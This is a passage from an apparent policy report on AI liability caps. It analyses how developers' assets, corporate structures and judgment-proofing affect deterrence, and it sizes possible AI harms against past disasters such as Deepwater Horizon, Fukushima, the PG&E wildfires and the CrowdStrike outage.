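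I would expect liability to matter more when a lawsuit can threaten the company as quickly as a rival can.

### When the people in charge have different stakes

An accident could cost shareholders $1 trillion and the chief executive far less. Executives also tend to stay for only a few years. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of one during an executive's four-year tenure is about 0.4%. A missed sales target, by contrast, could affect this year's bonus. Trout cited research on dangerous technologies that found organizations struggle to hold managers accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

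Managers can also be more cautious than shareholders. In *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) argued that managers' dislike of risk could offset some of the excessive risk-taking that deposit insurance encourages. A founder whose wealth is mostly in one company might be especially careful, or might accept a large risk for the chance to build the first superintelligent system, and the company's market value wouldn't reflect either motive.

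Shareholders also differ in what they stand to lose. A pension fund that owns shares in every leading developer loses little when one overtakes another, but it loses a lot if an accident ruins them all. It may also own banks and power companies that the accident would damage. The fund therefore has more reason to want caution than an investor in a single developer, but it usually has little say over when a model is released.

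### A company with little left to protect

Franchise value can disappear long before an accident. Suppose a developer owes lenders $20 billion next year, but its business is worth only $15 billion. If nothing changes, the owners will get nothing. Releasing a risky model has a 30% chance of making the business worth $60 billion, which would leave the owners $40 billion after repaying the lenders. It also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The owners' expected gain from the release is $12 billion, and they would lose nothing in a catastrophe.

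A liability cap wouldn't change this decision, because *A* is already close to zero. But estimates of *A* need updating, because a developer that investors now value at $1 trillion could be in this position after a few bad years.

Some evidence suggests that companies take less care as they approach failure. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 US companies that discharged pollutants into public waterways and later declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, their rate of releasing pollution above permitted limits rose by 50%. After they filed, it returned to its earlier level. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found that oil and gas companies also polluted more intensively as their finances worsened.

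These companies may have been short of money for maintenance rather than deliberately gambling, but the result is the same for people downstream. The improvement after bankruptcy suggests that the most dangerous time may be before a company fails, while its existing managers are still trying to save it.

### Which caps matter for one developer

The developer from the start of this section has $200 billion in liquid assets and is worth $1 trillion after an accident. Suppose it owes $1.5 trillion in damages. The table shows how much different caps would save its owners, depending on what counts towards *A*. The last column assumes that a backlash against the industry has reduced the company's value to $300 billion.

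| Cap | Liquid assets only (*A* = $200 billion) | Value after the accident (*A* = $1 trillion) | Value after an industry collapse (*A* = $300 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | $184 billion | $984 billion | $284 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion | $200 billion |
| $200 billion | None | $800 billion | $100 billion |
| $600 billion | None | $400 billion | None |
| $1.2 trillion | None | None | None |

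If the company kept its $1 trillion value, a $200 billion cap would remove four-fifths of what a judgment could take from the owners. Someone who looked only at liquid assets would wrongly conclude that the cap did not weaken deterrence.

The choice of measure matters only for liabilities above $200 billion. If the developer owed $150 billion, it could pay from its liquid assets, and a $100 billion cap would save the owners $50 billion in all three cases. For larger liabilities, the cap's effect is worth calculating with several values of *A*, because nobody can know in advance how much of the company would survive.

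The calculation also needs to include the lost business. If the developer was worth $1.5 trillion before the accident and $1 trillion after it, a $200 billion cap would reduce the owners' total loss from $1.5 trillion to $700 billion. In the industry collapse, the same cap would reduce their loss only from $1.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion, so they would have almost as much reason to prevent the accident as they would without the cap.

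## Checking whether assets can be moved out of reach

The estimates of *A* so far assume that victims can collect from everything a developer owns. But a company can use asset partitioning, which means placing a hazardous activity and its valuable assets in separate legal entities so that victims of the activity cannot reach those assets. If this works, a cap that looks low beside the wealth of the whole corporate group may make no difference, because victims could collect only what one small subsidiary owns.

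### Ways to lower *A*

Suppose a developer has no debt and owns $20 billion in cash, $30 billion in AI chips, and $50 billion in models. The table shows how much victims could still claim as the owners take three steps in turn.

| Step | Left for victims |
|---|---|
| None | $100 billion |
| Pay shareholders a $15 billion dividend | $85 billion |
| Borrow $30 billion against the chips and pay that out too | $55 billion |
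| Give the models to a sister company, which licenses them back | $5 billion |

The owners are no poorer, because they have the $45 billion in cash and still own the sister company. The loan helps them only because the money leaves the business. If the developer kept the $30 billion, victims could claim that cash instead of the chips. Selling the chips to a leasing company and renting them back works the same way.

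A corporate group can start in the same position by giving the dangerous work to a new subsidiary that has $5 billion and rents chips and licenses models from its affiliates. It can also move the lawsuits, instead of the assets, after the harm occurs.

Dividends also weaken the result in Beard's model that a firm unable to pay damages in full may spend too much on care, because it would lose the money anyway if an accident happened. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) replied in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that the firm's owners would pay themselves any spare cash as a dividend, so each dollar spent on care costs them a full dollar. A developer that needs all its cash for computing has less freedom to pay dividends.

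### What courts can undo

A developer that took these steps just after an accident would probably lose much of the benefit. Fraudulent transfer law lets creditors, or a bankruptcy trustee acting for them, recover assets that a company moved to put them out of creditors' reach. They can also recover assets that the company transferred for much less than they were worth, if it was insolvent or the transfer left it with too little capital. These claims usually cover only transfers made within the previous two to four years, so they work poorly against a structure that a financially healthy company set up long before an accident.

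Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts. As Akey and Appel (2020) explain in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, a study of industrial pollution, this requires some abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud or a failure to keep the companies' affairs separate. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget don't count as abuse, because parents normally do both. Victims often argue that the subsidiary had too little money, but that argument rarely succeeds by itself. In the 1966 case *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a taxi owner divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to make the owner pay on that ground alone.

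However, a parent is always responsible for its own conduct. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic site if the parent itself ran the facility, but not merely because it supervised the subsidiary. This direct liability could matter more than veil piercing in AI. If the parent's researchers train a model and its executives decide to release it, victims can sue the parent for negligence, whichever company owns the model. To protect itself reliably, the parent would have to let the subsidiary make those decisions, and few developers would want to give up that much control over their main product.

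Let *a* be the most the owners could lose if victims could reach only the subsidiary, and *r* the probability that a court lets them reach the whole group. Without a cap, the owners' expected loss from a liability *L* is

*r* × min(*L*, *A*) + (1 − *r*) × min(*L*, *a*)

If *A* is $100 billion, *a* is $5 billion and *r* is 30%, a $100 billion liability costs the owners $33.5 billion on average, so using *a* alone would greatly understate what they have at stake.

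### Owners who choose how much to lose

In Shavell's model, a firm's assets are fixed, but Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, let the owner choose them. In their example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, the license to run a cab. The medallion keeps its value, and the business earns another $200. There is a 10% chance of an accident that causes $1,000 of harm.

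With senior debt, the lender collects before the victims. It runs no risk, so it charges no interest, and after an accident the victims get the remaining $200. With junior debt, the victims collect first and take all $500. The lender gets nothing after an accident, so it demands about $333 when there is none. Senior debt leaves the owner $30 better off on average and the victims $30 worse off.

Surprisingly, senior debt also makes the owner more careful. Suppose the owner can halve a 20% chance of an accident through effort worth $18. With senior debt, the owner has $200 to lose, so the effort saves $20 on average and is worthwhile. The interest on junior debt reduces the owner's stake to $167, so the effort saves only $16.70 and is no longer worthwhile.

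If the owner can also decide how much to borrow, they can borrow $500 against both the medallion and the earnings and take the extra $200 out of the business. The owner then has nothing left to lose, so they make no effort.

In the general model, the business will produce *v* and owes senior debt of *D*, which leaves *v* − *D* for victims. The owner keeps borrowing until

benefit from taking out one more dollar = probability that the business can pay for its harm in full

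The owner gets each borrowed dollar now and repays it only if the business stays solvent. If it doesn't, the lender is repaid from money that would otherwise go to the victims. With a 5% chance of insolvency, borrowing another dollar is worthwhile if the owner gets more than 95 cents of benefit from it. So even a firm that could have paid for its worst accident may borrow so much that it no longer can.

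By the same reasoning, a developer with a 0.1% annual chance of a ruinous accident gains only a tenth of a cent a year from each dollar it moves out of reach, so expensive borrowing would not be worth it. But moving $100 billion out of reach would gain it $100 million a year, enough to justify a legal structure that cost $10 million.

Che and Spier used the taxi example to compare remedies. Putting victims ahead of lenders ends the excessive borrowing but makes all debt junior, which gives the owner a weaker incentive to take care. Making the lender pay the victims' remaining losses is worse, because the lender then demands $400, leaving the owner with only $100 to lose. They prefer a rule that lets the owner borrow the necessary $300 as senior debt and ranks any further loans behind the victims' claims.

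The case against lender liability depends on lenders being unable to see how careful the borrower is. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examined a 2008 court ruling that exposed some companies' creditors to the cost of environmental damage. Loans became more expensive, as Che and Spier would expect, but pollution fell among the affected companies. Lenders may therefore improve safety when they can monitor a danger, which is easier with known chemicals than with a new AI model.

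### Could liability disappear altogether?

In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki argued that devices like these would eventually defeat the system of money judgments, which the paper compared to a poker game in which players can win without putting their chips at risk. Keeping assets in separate companies had once required too much paperwork for most businesses, but computers had lowered the cost. LoPucki expected competition to push companies to copy rivals that had made themselves judgment-proof.

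In one of LoPucki's examples, an operating company sells goods on credit and transfers its customers' debts to a finance subsidiary. The subsidiary pays for the debts with a bank loan, and the operating company passes the cash to its shareholders. People injured by the goods can seize the operating company's shares in the subsidiary, but the bank collects from the subsidiary first.

LoPucki also pointed to bankruptcy records, in which the share of liquidations that paid unsecured creditors anything fell from 20% in 1976 to 5% in 1991–92. These figures don't show that the companies planned to leave creditors unpaid, since many could simply have run out of money. LoPucki accepted that large businesses made themselves judgment-proof less often, and that a subsidiary alone rarely protects a group completely.

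In *Corporate judgment proofing*, White tested LoPucki's account with financial data on almost all US public companies. After looking at their secured debt, insurance and assets relative to liabilities, White called the account "fictional". In *The inherent irrationality of judgment proofing*, Schwarcz also thought existing constraints were adequate. White's evidence is a good reason not to assume that a large developer has hidden its assets. But it describes companies in general, and White agreed that the real concern is mass injuries, where the reward for avoiding liability is much larger.

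### What hazardous industries did

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that take many years to cause disease, which gives a company time to move its assets. They argued that large companies would hand their riskiest work to small ones, and tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering US industries between 1967 and 1980. According to Che and Spier, the analysis found a 20% increase in the number of small corporations. A book chapter by Ringleb and Wiggins links the entry of small companies into risky sectors to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

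A rise in the number of small firms could mean that large firms handed work to them or that small firms entered on their own, and in both cases victims face firms with less money. Van 't Veld and colleagues showed that small firms could enter on their own because the option of bankruptcy lowers their costs and lets them undercut larger rivals. They treated this as an addition to Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation, and noted that a 1992 study of the same data had found more direct evidence of outsourcing.

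Evidence from oil shipping is mixed on whether companies respond to higher liability by shifting risky work to others. In 1990, once it was clear that a new US law would effectively remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would cut back shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it arrived, and to bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Van 't Veld and colleagues also reported that the share of ocean-going tankers trading in the US that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the law, so the law can't explain the whole increase. But Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks which found that higher liability for spills led oil companies to do more of their own shipping, perhaps because they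 needed better control over safety.

Which response is more likely depends partly on whether size makes a firm safer. Van 't Veld and colleagues found that liability favors large firms if, at the same safety spending per unit of output, doubling a firm's size cuts its accident rate per unit by at least half. A small company could hardly afford to train a frontier model, but it could run or customize one, so outsourcing to judgment-proof firms seems more likely in deployment than in training.

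### Pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling

Akey and Appel used the Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* decision as a natural experiment. Before the decision, courts in about half the country could hold a parent company liable because it controlled its subsidiary, or merely had the power to. The Court rejected those tests, so parents in that half of the country gained protection. Courts elsewhere already used a narrower test, so little changed there.

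The study covered 6,953 parent corporations, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. It compared plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling, including plants with the same parent. The plants whose parents gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. Plants with publicly traded parents increased it by about 17%, while plants without a parent company showed no effect. Production and employment didn't change noticeably, but plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where a parent's protection matters most.

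The headline figure is less reliable than it looks. Nearly 85% of the plants' records show no ground pollution, so Akey and Appel added one pound to each amount before taking logarithms. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, describe research showing that results from this method depend on the units of measurement and shouldn't be read as percentages.

Other economists reanalyzed Akey and Appel's data with Poisson regression, a common alternative, and estimated a 5% fall in pollution instead of a rise. The margin of error ran from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%. Capponi and Qu found that Poisson regression can be a poor choice for data with many zeros, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the original result was wrong. The finding about process improvements is less vulnerable to this objection because it is based only on whether a plant made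 one.

The study is reasonable evidence that protecting parent companies from liability weakens precaution, but it doesn't give a percentage that applies to AI. It covers only cleanup costs under one environmental law, and other regulations still limited how much the plants could pollute.

### The Texas two-step

In a Texas two-step, a solvent company facing mass lawsuits uses a Texas law to divide itself in two. One company takes the business, and the other takes the lawsuits, usually with a promise of money from its affiliates. The second company then files for bankruptcy, which pauses the suits against it. Courts have often paused suits against the affiliates too, even though the affiliates never filed for bankruptcy.

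Johnson & Johnson tried this in 2021 with claims that its talc products caused cancer. The new company, LTL Management, could call on about $61.5 billion from its affiliates. That promise helped answer the charge that the division had cheated creditors, but it also led the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reject the bankruptcy in January 2023 because LTL was not in financial distress. LTL filed again with less funding, and a judge dismissed that case too. Another subsidiary, Red River Talc, made a third attempt in Texas, where a judge rejected its plan in March 2025 because of problems with the claimants' vote and overly broad legal releases.

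Georgia-Pacific has had more success with its asbestos claims, which it moved to a company called Bestwall. Bestwall filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017. The Fourth Circuit upheld a pause on suits against Georgia-Pacific in 2023, and in August 2025 it refused to dismiss the bankruptcy even though Bestwall could pay its debts. At the start of 2026, a company's chances of success therefore still depended heavily on where it filed.

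The Supreme Court made the strategy less attractive in 2024, when it ruled in the Purdue Pharma case that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot release parties other than the debtor from claims without the claimants' consent. Asbestos cases have special rules.

If the affiliates' promise can be relied on, a two-step may not lower the maximum the owners could eventually pay, but the delay can still save them a lot. If they can earn 8% a year on their money, paying $10 billion eight years late costs them only about $5.4 billion in today's terms. Delay also pressures victims to settle for less. An AI accident that injured thousands of people could lead to the kind of mass litigation for which companies have used this strategy.

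### Which companies train, own and sell AI models

To apply this check to a developer, a reader needs to know which company employs the researchers, which owns the trained models, which decides to release them and which holds the money. The table lists some of the main companies in four groups as of late 2025.

| Group | Parent | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI OpCo, LLC and OpenAI Ireland, which contract with customers |
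| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC, which also contracts with US customers | Anthropic Ireland, which contracts with European customers |
| Google | Alphabet Inc. | Google LLC, which sells AI services, and DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British research company |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. | A joint venture, mostly owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl, that is building a data center for Meta to lease |

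None of this shows an intention to avoid liability. Companies set up foreign subsidiaries for reasons of tax, employment and privacy law, and joint ventures to raise money. Meta's leased data center would be largely out of victims' reach, but so would Anthropic's leased equipment. Leasing is a normal way to get computing power quickly.

A customer contract shows which company sells access to a model, but not necessarily which one trained or owns it. US listed companies must publish a list of their significant subsidiaries, but the list doesn't show what each one owns. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, it named more than half a dozen OpenAI companies as well as Microsoft. Victims of an AI accident would probably also name several companies and use the court's powers to find out what each one did.

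The answers could matter most for a group with large unrelated businesses. If xAI operates as a separate company within SpaceX and makes its own decisions, a judgment against xAI would not normally reach SpaceX's rockets and satellites. If SpaceX's own staff run the AI work, it might. Where the facts are unclear, it makes sense to calculate first with the whole group's *A*, then with the assets of the smallest company that might be the only defendant.

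### How a cap changes the reward for partitioning

A low cap makes partitioning less worthwhile, because it limits what the owners could save by moving assets. If the chance of an accident is *p*, moving the dangerous work to a subsidiary saves the owners on average

*p* × (min(*L*, *K*, *A*) − min(*L*, *K*, *a*))

Suppose a corporate group has $500 billion to lose and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion liability. It could move the risky work to a subsidiary with $10 billion, but running the two companies separately would cost an extra $20 million a year. Assume for now that courts would respect the separation and that the move wouldn't change the chance of an accident.

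| Cap | Yearly saving from partitioning | Does the group partition? | Owners' loss in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 million | Yes | $10 billion |
| $50 billion | $40 million | Yes | $10 billion |
| $25 billion | $15 million | No | $25 billion |
| $10 billion | Nothing | No | $10 billion |

In this example, the owners lose more with a $25 billion cap than with no cap, because the cap makes partitioning pointless. Any cap between $10 billion and $30 billion would have this effect. If a court had a 25% chance of reaching the whole group despite the partition, the upper limit would rise to about $37 billion.

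This argument supports a moderate cap only where partitioning is cheap and likely to succeed. White's data suggest that this is uncommon among large companies. A legislature could also address the problem directly, without a cap, by requiring the parent to guarantee its subsidiary's liabilities.

A cap that applies to each legal entity separately can encourage a corporate group to split its assets among its companies unevenly. Suppose a statute caps every company's liability at $10 billion, and victims can sue both the company that trained a model and the one that sold it. A group with ample assets in both could owe $20 billion, so it would have a reason to keep very little in one of them. A cap based on each company's own revenue would similarly reward a group for putting the dangerous work in a company with hardly any revenue.

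Splitting assets among separate companies can also defeat a rule that removes the cap for reckless conduct. If the reckless company has only $10 billion, removing a $16 billion cap costs its owners nothing extra. Treating all companies under common control as one developer would close these gaps, provided the parent must also pay what its subsidiary owes.

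## How large past disasters were and who paid for them

No AI accident has yet cost close to $16 billion or $200 billion, the caps discussed so far, so the cost of disasters in other industries is the best available guide to how large a harm could be. Dollar amounts are in the money of the time unless a price year follows them. US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 2010 and 2025, so the older amounts would be larger in today's dollars.

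### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the company responsible for an offshore well strictly liable for spills, but capped damages for lost profits, ruined property and harm to nature at $75 million. By the end of 2018 BP had still recorded pre-tax charges of $67 billion, almost 900 times the cap and roughly $95 billion in 2025 prices.

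The cap did not protect BP because its conditions were strict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*, a company loses the protection if it was grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct, or if breaking a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill. BP waived the cap in October 2010, according to Insurance Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* (2010). By then it had set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration. It would probably have lost the cap anyway, because a federal judge found in September 2014 that BP had committed willful misconduct, according to Claims Journal's *BP's Gulf Oil Spill Costs Nearly $50B* (2014).

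BP would have owed far more than $75 million even if the cap had applied. The cap did not limit cleanup costs, which had passed $10 billion by early 2011, or the $4.5 billion in civil and criminal fines that BP later agreed to pay. Using $75 million as BP's *K* would therefore have understated it by at least $14 billion.

BP could pay because it was very large. It was worth £122 billion, or about $190 billion, before the spill (Bond 2011, *BP's Gulf of Mexico oil spill*). *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna) estimated that BP lost about $25 billion of its value in the first ten days. Within two months its shares had fallen by almost half, a drop of more than $90 billion. BP paid into the compensation fund in installments over three and a half years and planned to sell $30 billion of assets. It also recovered money from other companies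 involved in the well, including the well's part-owners Anadarko and MOEX. BP later said the accident "could have put the very existence of our company at risk".

Taxpayers bore part of the cost. In July 2016, BP (2016) put the total charge at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax, so lower tax bills covered more than a quarter of it. When a company can deduct damages from its taxable profits, earlier calculations in which a dollar of damages costs the owners a dollar overstate both the owners' loss and the saving from a cap, in the same proportion.

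BP's bill is also an imperfect measure of the harm. It includes fines, which are not themselves a loss to society, and its figure for the damage to nature is what BP agreed to pay. Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*, asked households whether they would pay higher taxes for a program to prevent another such spill. They put the value of preventing the same injuries at $17.2 billion, about twice the $8.8 billion that BP's settlement provided for natural resources. The $17.2 billion is uncertain because people answering a survey don't actually have to pay, but leaving such losses out would value them at zero.

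A small drilling company could have caused the same spill and paid very little. At the time, the law required offshore operators to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, and a trust fund financed by a tax on oil could add at most $1 billion per incident. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that if Congress raised the liability cap without raising the amount operators had to show they could pay, a company could obey the law and still go bankrupt before paying more than a small fraction of the damage.

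### Fukushima

Japan had no cap on nuclear liability when a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was strictly liable for all the damage, and victims could not sue anyone else. But TEPCO's shares were worth about 3.4 trillion yen before the accident, and its expected compensation bill has since reached 13.67 trillion yen, according to Japan IR (2026), a website that summarizes company filings.

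The Japanese government kept TEPCO in business so that it could continue paying victims and supplying electricity. A state-backed body gives the company grants, which it pays out as compensation. By July 2026, TEPCO had received 11.5 trillion yen this way, plus 189 billion yen under an indemnity contract with the government, and had just applied for money for the 171st time (TEPCO 2026). Together these payments come to about $74 billion at the March 2026 exchange rate.

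TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are supposed to repay much of the money through annual contributions, so their customers bear part of the cost. The arrangement resembles the shared layer of the US nuclear scheme, except that Japan designed it after the accident. The government also took control of TEPCO in 2012 and planned to recover about 4 trillion yen of decontamination costs by selling its stake at a profit. That looks unlikely at recent prices, since the whole company had a market value of 983 billion yen in March 2026, according to Japan IR's *Application for Certification of Change to the Special Business Plan* (2026).

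In 2023 the government put the total cost of the accident at 23.4 trillion yen, including dismantling the reactors and storing contaminated soil. This is about $150 billion at the March 2026 exchange rate, but would have been nearly twice that at the 2011 rate.

Although TEPCO's liability was unlimited, its owners could lose no more than the company was worth, which was about a quarter of the compensation alone, and the rescue left them with some of that value. With the state's money, victims received much more than TEPCO could have paid on its own. That money did not strengthen deterrence and may have weakened it, if nuclear operators now expect similar rescues.

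### The California wildfires

PG&E, the utility that paid victims partly in shares, also faced liability without a cap. Its power lines started several of the fires in northern California in 2017 and 2018. The worst, the Camp Fire of November 2018, killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California courts make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility was not negligent.

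In January 2019 PG&E filed for bankruptcy, saying that its liabilities could exceed $30 billion. It eventually settled for about $25.5 billion:

- $13.5 billion for a trust that compensates individual victims, half of it in PG&E shares
- $11 billion for insurers that had already paid homeowners
- $1 billion for local governments

The trust has paid victims only about 70% of the amounts it approved, partly because what it could pay depended on PG&E's share price.

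PG&E was worth about $36 billion before the 2017 fires, more than it eventually agreed to pay, but it still went bankrupt. Its value fell to about $25 billion before the Camp Fire and to below $5 billion by mid-January 2019. Investors would not provide new money while nobody knew how much PG&E would owe or whether there would be more fires the next summer. An AI developer could also struggle to raise money if a flaw in its model had caused a disaster and it could not show that it had fixed the flaw.

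The settlement left out many of the fires' wider effects. Daoping Wang and colleagues (2021, *Nature Sustainability*) estimated that all of California's 2018 wildfires cost $148.5 billion. Burned buildings and other capital made up only $27.7 billion of that. The rest came from the health effects of smoke and from disruption to businesses, much of it far from the fires. PG&E did not cause every fire that year, so its share of the total is unclear.

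In 2019 California created a fund of about $21 billion to pay for future fires, financed by utilities' shareholders and customers. A utility that acted imprudently must repay the fund, but normally only up to 20% of the equity invested in its power lines and related equipment over a three-year period. The cap therefore rises with the utility's equity, and a utility can lose it by consciously disregarding safety.

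### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

Software can do billions of dollars of damage within hours, and the company whose product spreads the harm may pay almost nothing. In June 2017, Russian military hackers put the NotPetya malware into an update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by many Ukrainian businesses. The malware spread through company networks and permanently scrambled their data. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

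The Russian government paid nothing. A small family firm made M.E.Doc, and its assets would have covered only a trivial share of the losses even if victims had won a case against it. The companies hit by the malware and their insurers therefore bore most of the cost. Some of Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the parties settled in 2024.

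On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, accidentally caused an outage by sending customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost days of work. Parametrix, an insurance company that specializes in outages, estimated that the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of that loss.

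CrowdStrike was worth about $83 billion the day before the incident, so it could have raised the whole $5.4 billion. In the quarter that ended in October 2024, it recorded only about $34 million in related costs. No statute protected it, but its contracts generally limited a customer's recovery to the fees that customer had paid. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million and sued, alleging gross negligence to get around the contract. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability to Delta in the single-digit millions. Such contracts bind only the customers that sign them, so they would not protect an AI developer from claims by strangers its model harmed.

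The CrowdStrike outage is probably the most similar of these events to an accident with a widely used AI model, because one error reached millions of computers at once. It was relatively easy to repair. The update did not destroy data or spread to new machines, but an attacker could have designed one that did both.

### COVID-19 and smaller biological events

The coronavirus pandemic shows how much a severe biological event can cost, whatever its origin. The $16 trillion estimate that Friedman cited comes from a 2020 article by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers and covers only the United States. Lost output accounts for $7.6 trillion. The rest is the value they put on early deaths, at $7 million each, and on lasting illness and worse mental health.

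Cutler and Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States about $20 trillion in 2025 prices. They assumed that it would be largely over by the autumn of 2021, after about 625,000 American deaths. More than 1.1 million Americans eventually died, which makes the estimate too low, but the economy recovered faster than the forecast they used, which makes it too high. Because these errors offset each other to some extent, the estimate is still a reasonable order of magnitude.

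The US government spent more than $4 trillion on COVID-19 relief, which passed much of the economic loss to taxpayers. The people who became ill or died bore most of the rest, and no company paid for the pandemic.

Biological attacks can also be far smaller. The anthrax letters sent to US politicians and journalists in 2001 killed five people, and decontaminating the buildings cost about $320 million. The costs of the two events differ by a factor of about 50,000, mostly because anthrax does not spread easily from person to person. It is therefore hard to estimate the likely cost of a biological attack that a model might help with without knowing which disease it might involve.

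### Published scenarios for cyberattacks and engineered pandemics

Past cyberattacks have cost much less than the worst ones that insurers consider possible. In *Business Blackout* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined malware that damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and cuts off power to 93 million people. They estimated the economic loss at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, with more damaged generators and slower repairs. Insurance would cover only $21 billion to $71 billion.

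The attackers in that scenario don't use AI, but the cost of a blackout depends on how long the power is off, not on how the attackers wrote their malware. AI could make such an attack more likely or help the attackers reach more generators at once. It could also help defenders find security flaws first, so the scenario is more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its probability.

In 2023 Lloyd's published another scenario, in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts businesses around the world. Lloyd's estimated that the attack would reduce output by $3.5 trillion over five years. Much of this would be sales that companies lost because their customers could not pay, and courts probably would not order anyone to pay for most of it.

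Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) considers an AI model that can help a novice about as well as a human expert could, with nothing to stop people from misusing it. Righetti estimated that such a model might add 12,000 expected deaths a year, with damage worth about $100 billion. These averages include many years without an epidemic. Dividing them by the increase in the yearly chance of an attack that starts an epidemic, which Righetti put at a little under one percentage point, implies about 1.4 million deaths and $12 trillion of damage per epidemic.

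The result is close to the cost of COVID-19 in the United States, but the similarity doesn't independently confirm it, since people imagining an engineered epidemic are likely to start from the one they lived through. The result also depends on judgments about how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and there is very little evidence for either. Effective safeguards would lower the yearly figures, but not necessarily the damage from an attack that got past them.

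### Which developers could pay

The table shows how a developer would fare if it owed the full amount for each event. It uses the cash and market values given earlier, including the proceeds from Anthropic's listing, but only valuations for SpaceX and OpenAI. Amounts are in approximate 2025 dollars, except for Fukushima's, which is the 2023 yen estimate converted at the March 2026 exchange rate.

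| Event | Amount | Could pay from cash | Could probably pay by borrowing or selling shares | Probably could not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | $5.5 billion | Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft | OpenAI, SpaceX | Arcee |
| NotPetya | $13 billion | Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft | OpenAI, SpaceX | Arcee |
| PG&E wildfire settlement | $32 billion | Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft | OpenAI, SpaceX | Arcee |
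| Deepwater Horizon | $95 billion | Alphabet, Anthropic | Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX | Arcee |
| Fukushima | $150 billion | Anthropic | Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX, perhaps OpenAI | Arcee |
| Blackout scenario, milder version | $330 billion | None | Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX | Arcee, perhaps OpenAI |
| Blackout scenario, extreme version | $1.4 trillion | None | Alphabet, Microsoft | Anthropic, Arcee, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX |
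| COVID-19, US losses | $20 trillion | None | None | All seven |

The largest developers are now valuable enough that they could probably pay for any of the industrial accidents and software failures in the table. Deepwater Horizon cost BP about a third of its value before the spill, but the same bill would be about 5% of Anthropic's value. The six largest developers are worth about $13.7 trillion together, which would not cover another COVID-19 even if a court could take everything they own. Arcee could not pay for even the smallest event in the table.

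The middle column is the least certain, because a disaster would reduce a developer's value just when it needed to raise money. PG&E went bankrupt over a bill equal to about 70% of its earlier value. The table therefore lists Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX as doubtful to pay $1.4 trillion, although each has recently been worth more than that. PG&E is only one company, and it was unusual in needing regulators' permission to raise its prices, so its bankruptcy doesn't establish a general threshold. Anthropic's place in the first column is also uncertain because of its computing commitments.

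Insurance would add little for the larger events. Trout chose $20 billion for the test described earlier because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. That is more than NotPetya cost but less than PG&E's settlement. Trout also thought existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which would rule out coverage for many of the worst cyberattacks.

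If a large developer owed the full amount for each event, a $16 billion cap would reduce what it paid for the wildfires and everything below them in the table. A $200 billion cap would make no difference for any of the accidents that have happened, but it would save the largest developers a great deal in either blackout.

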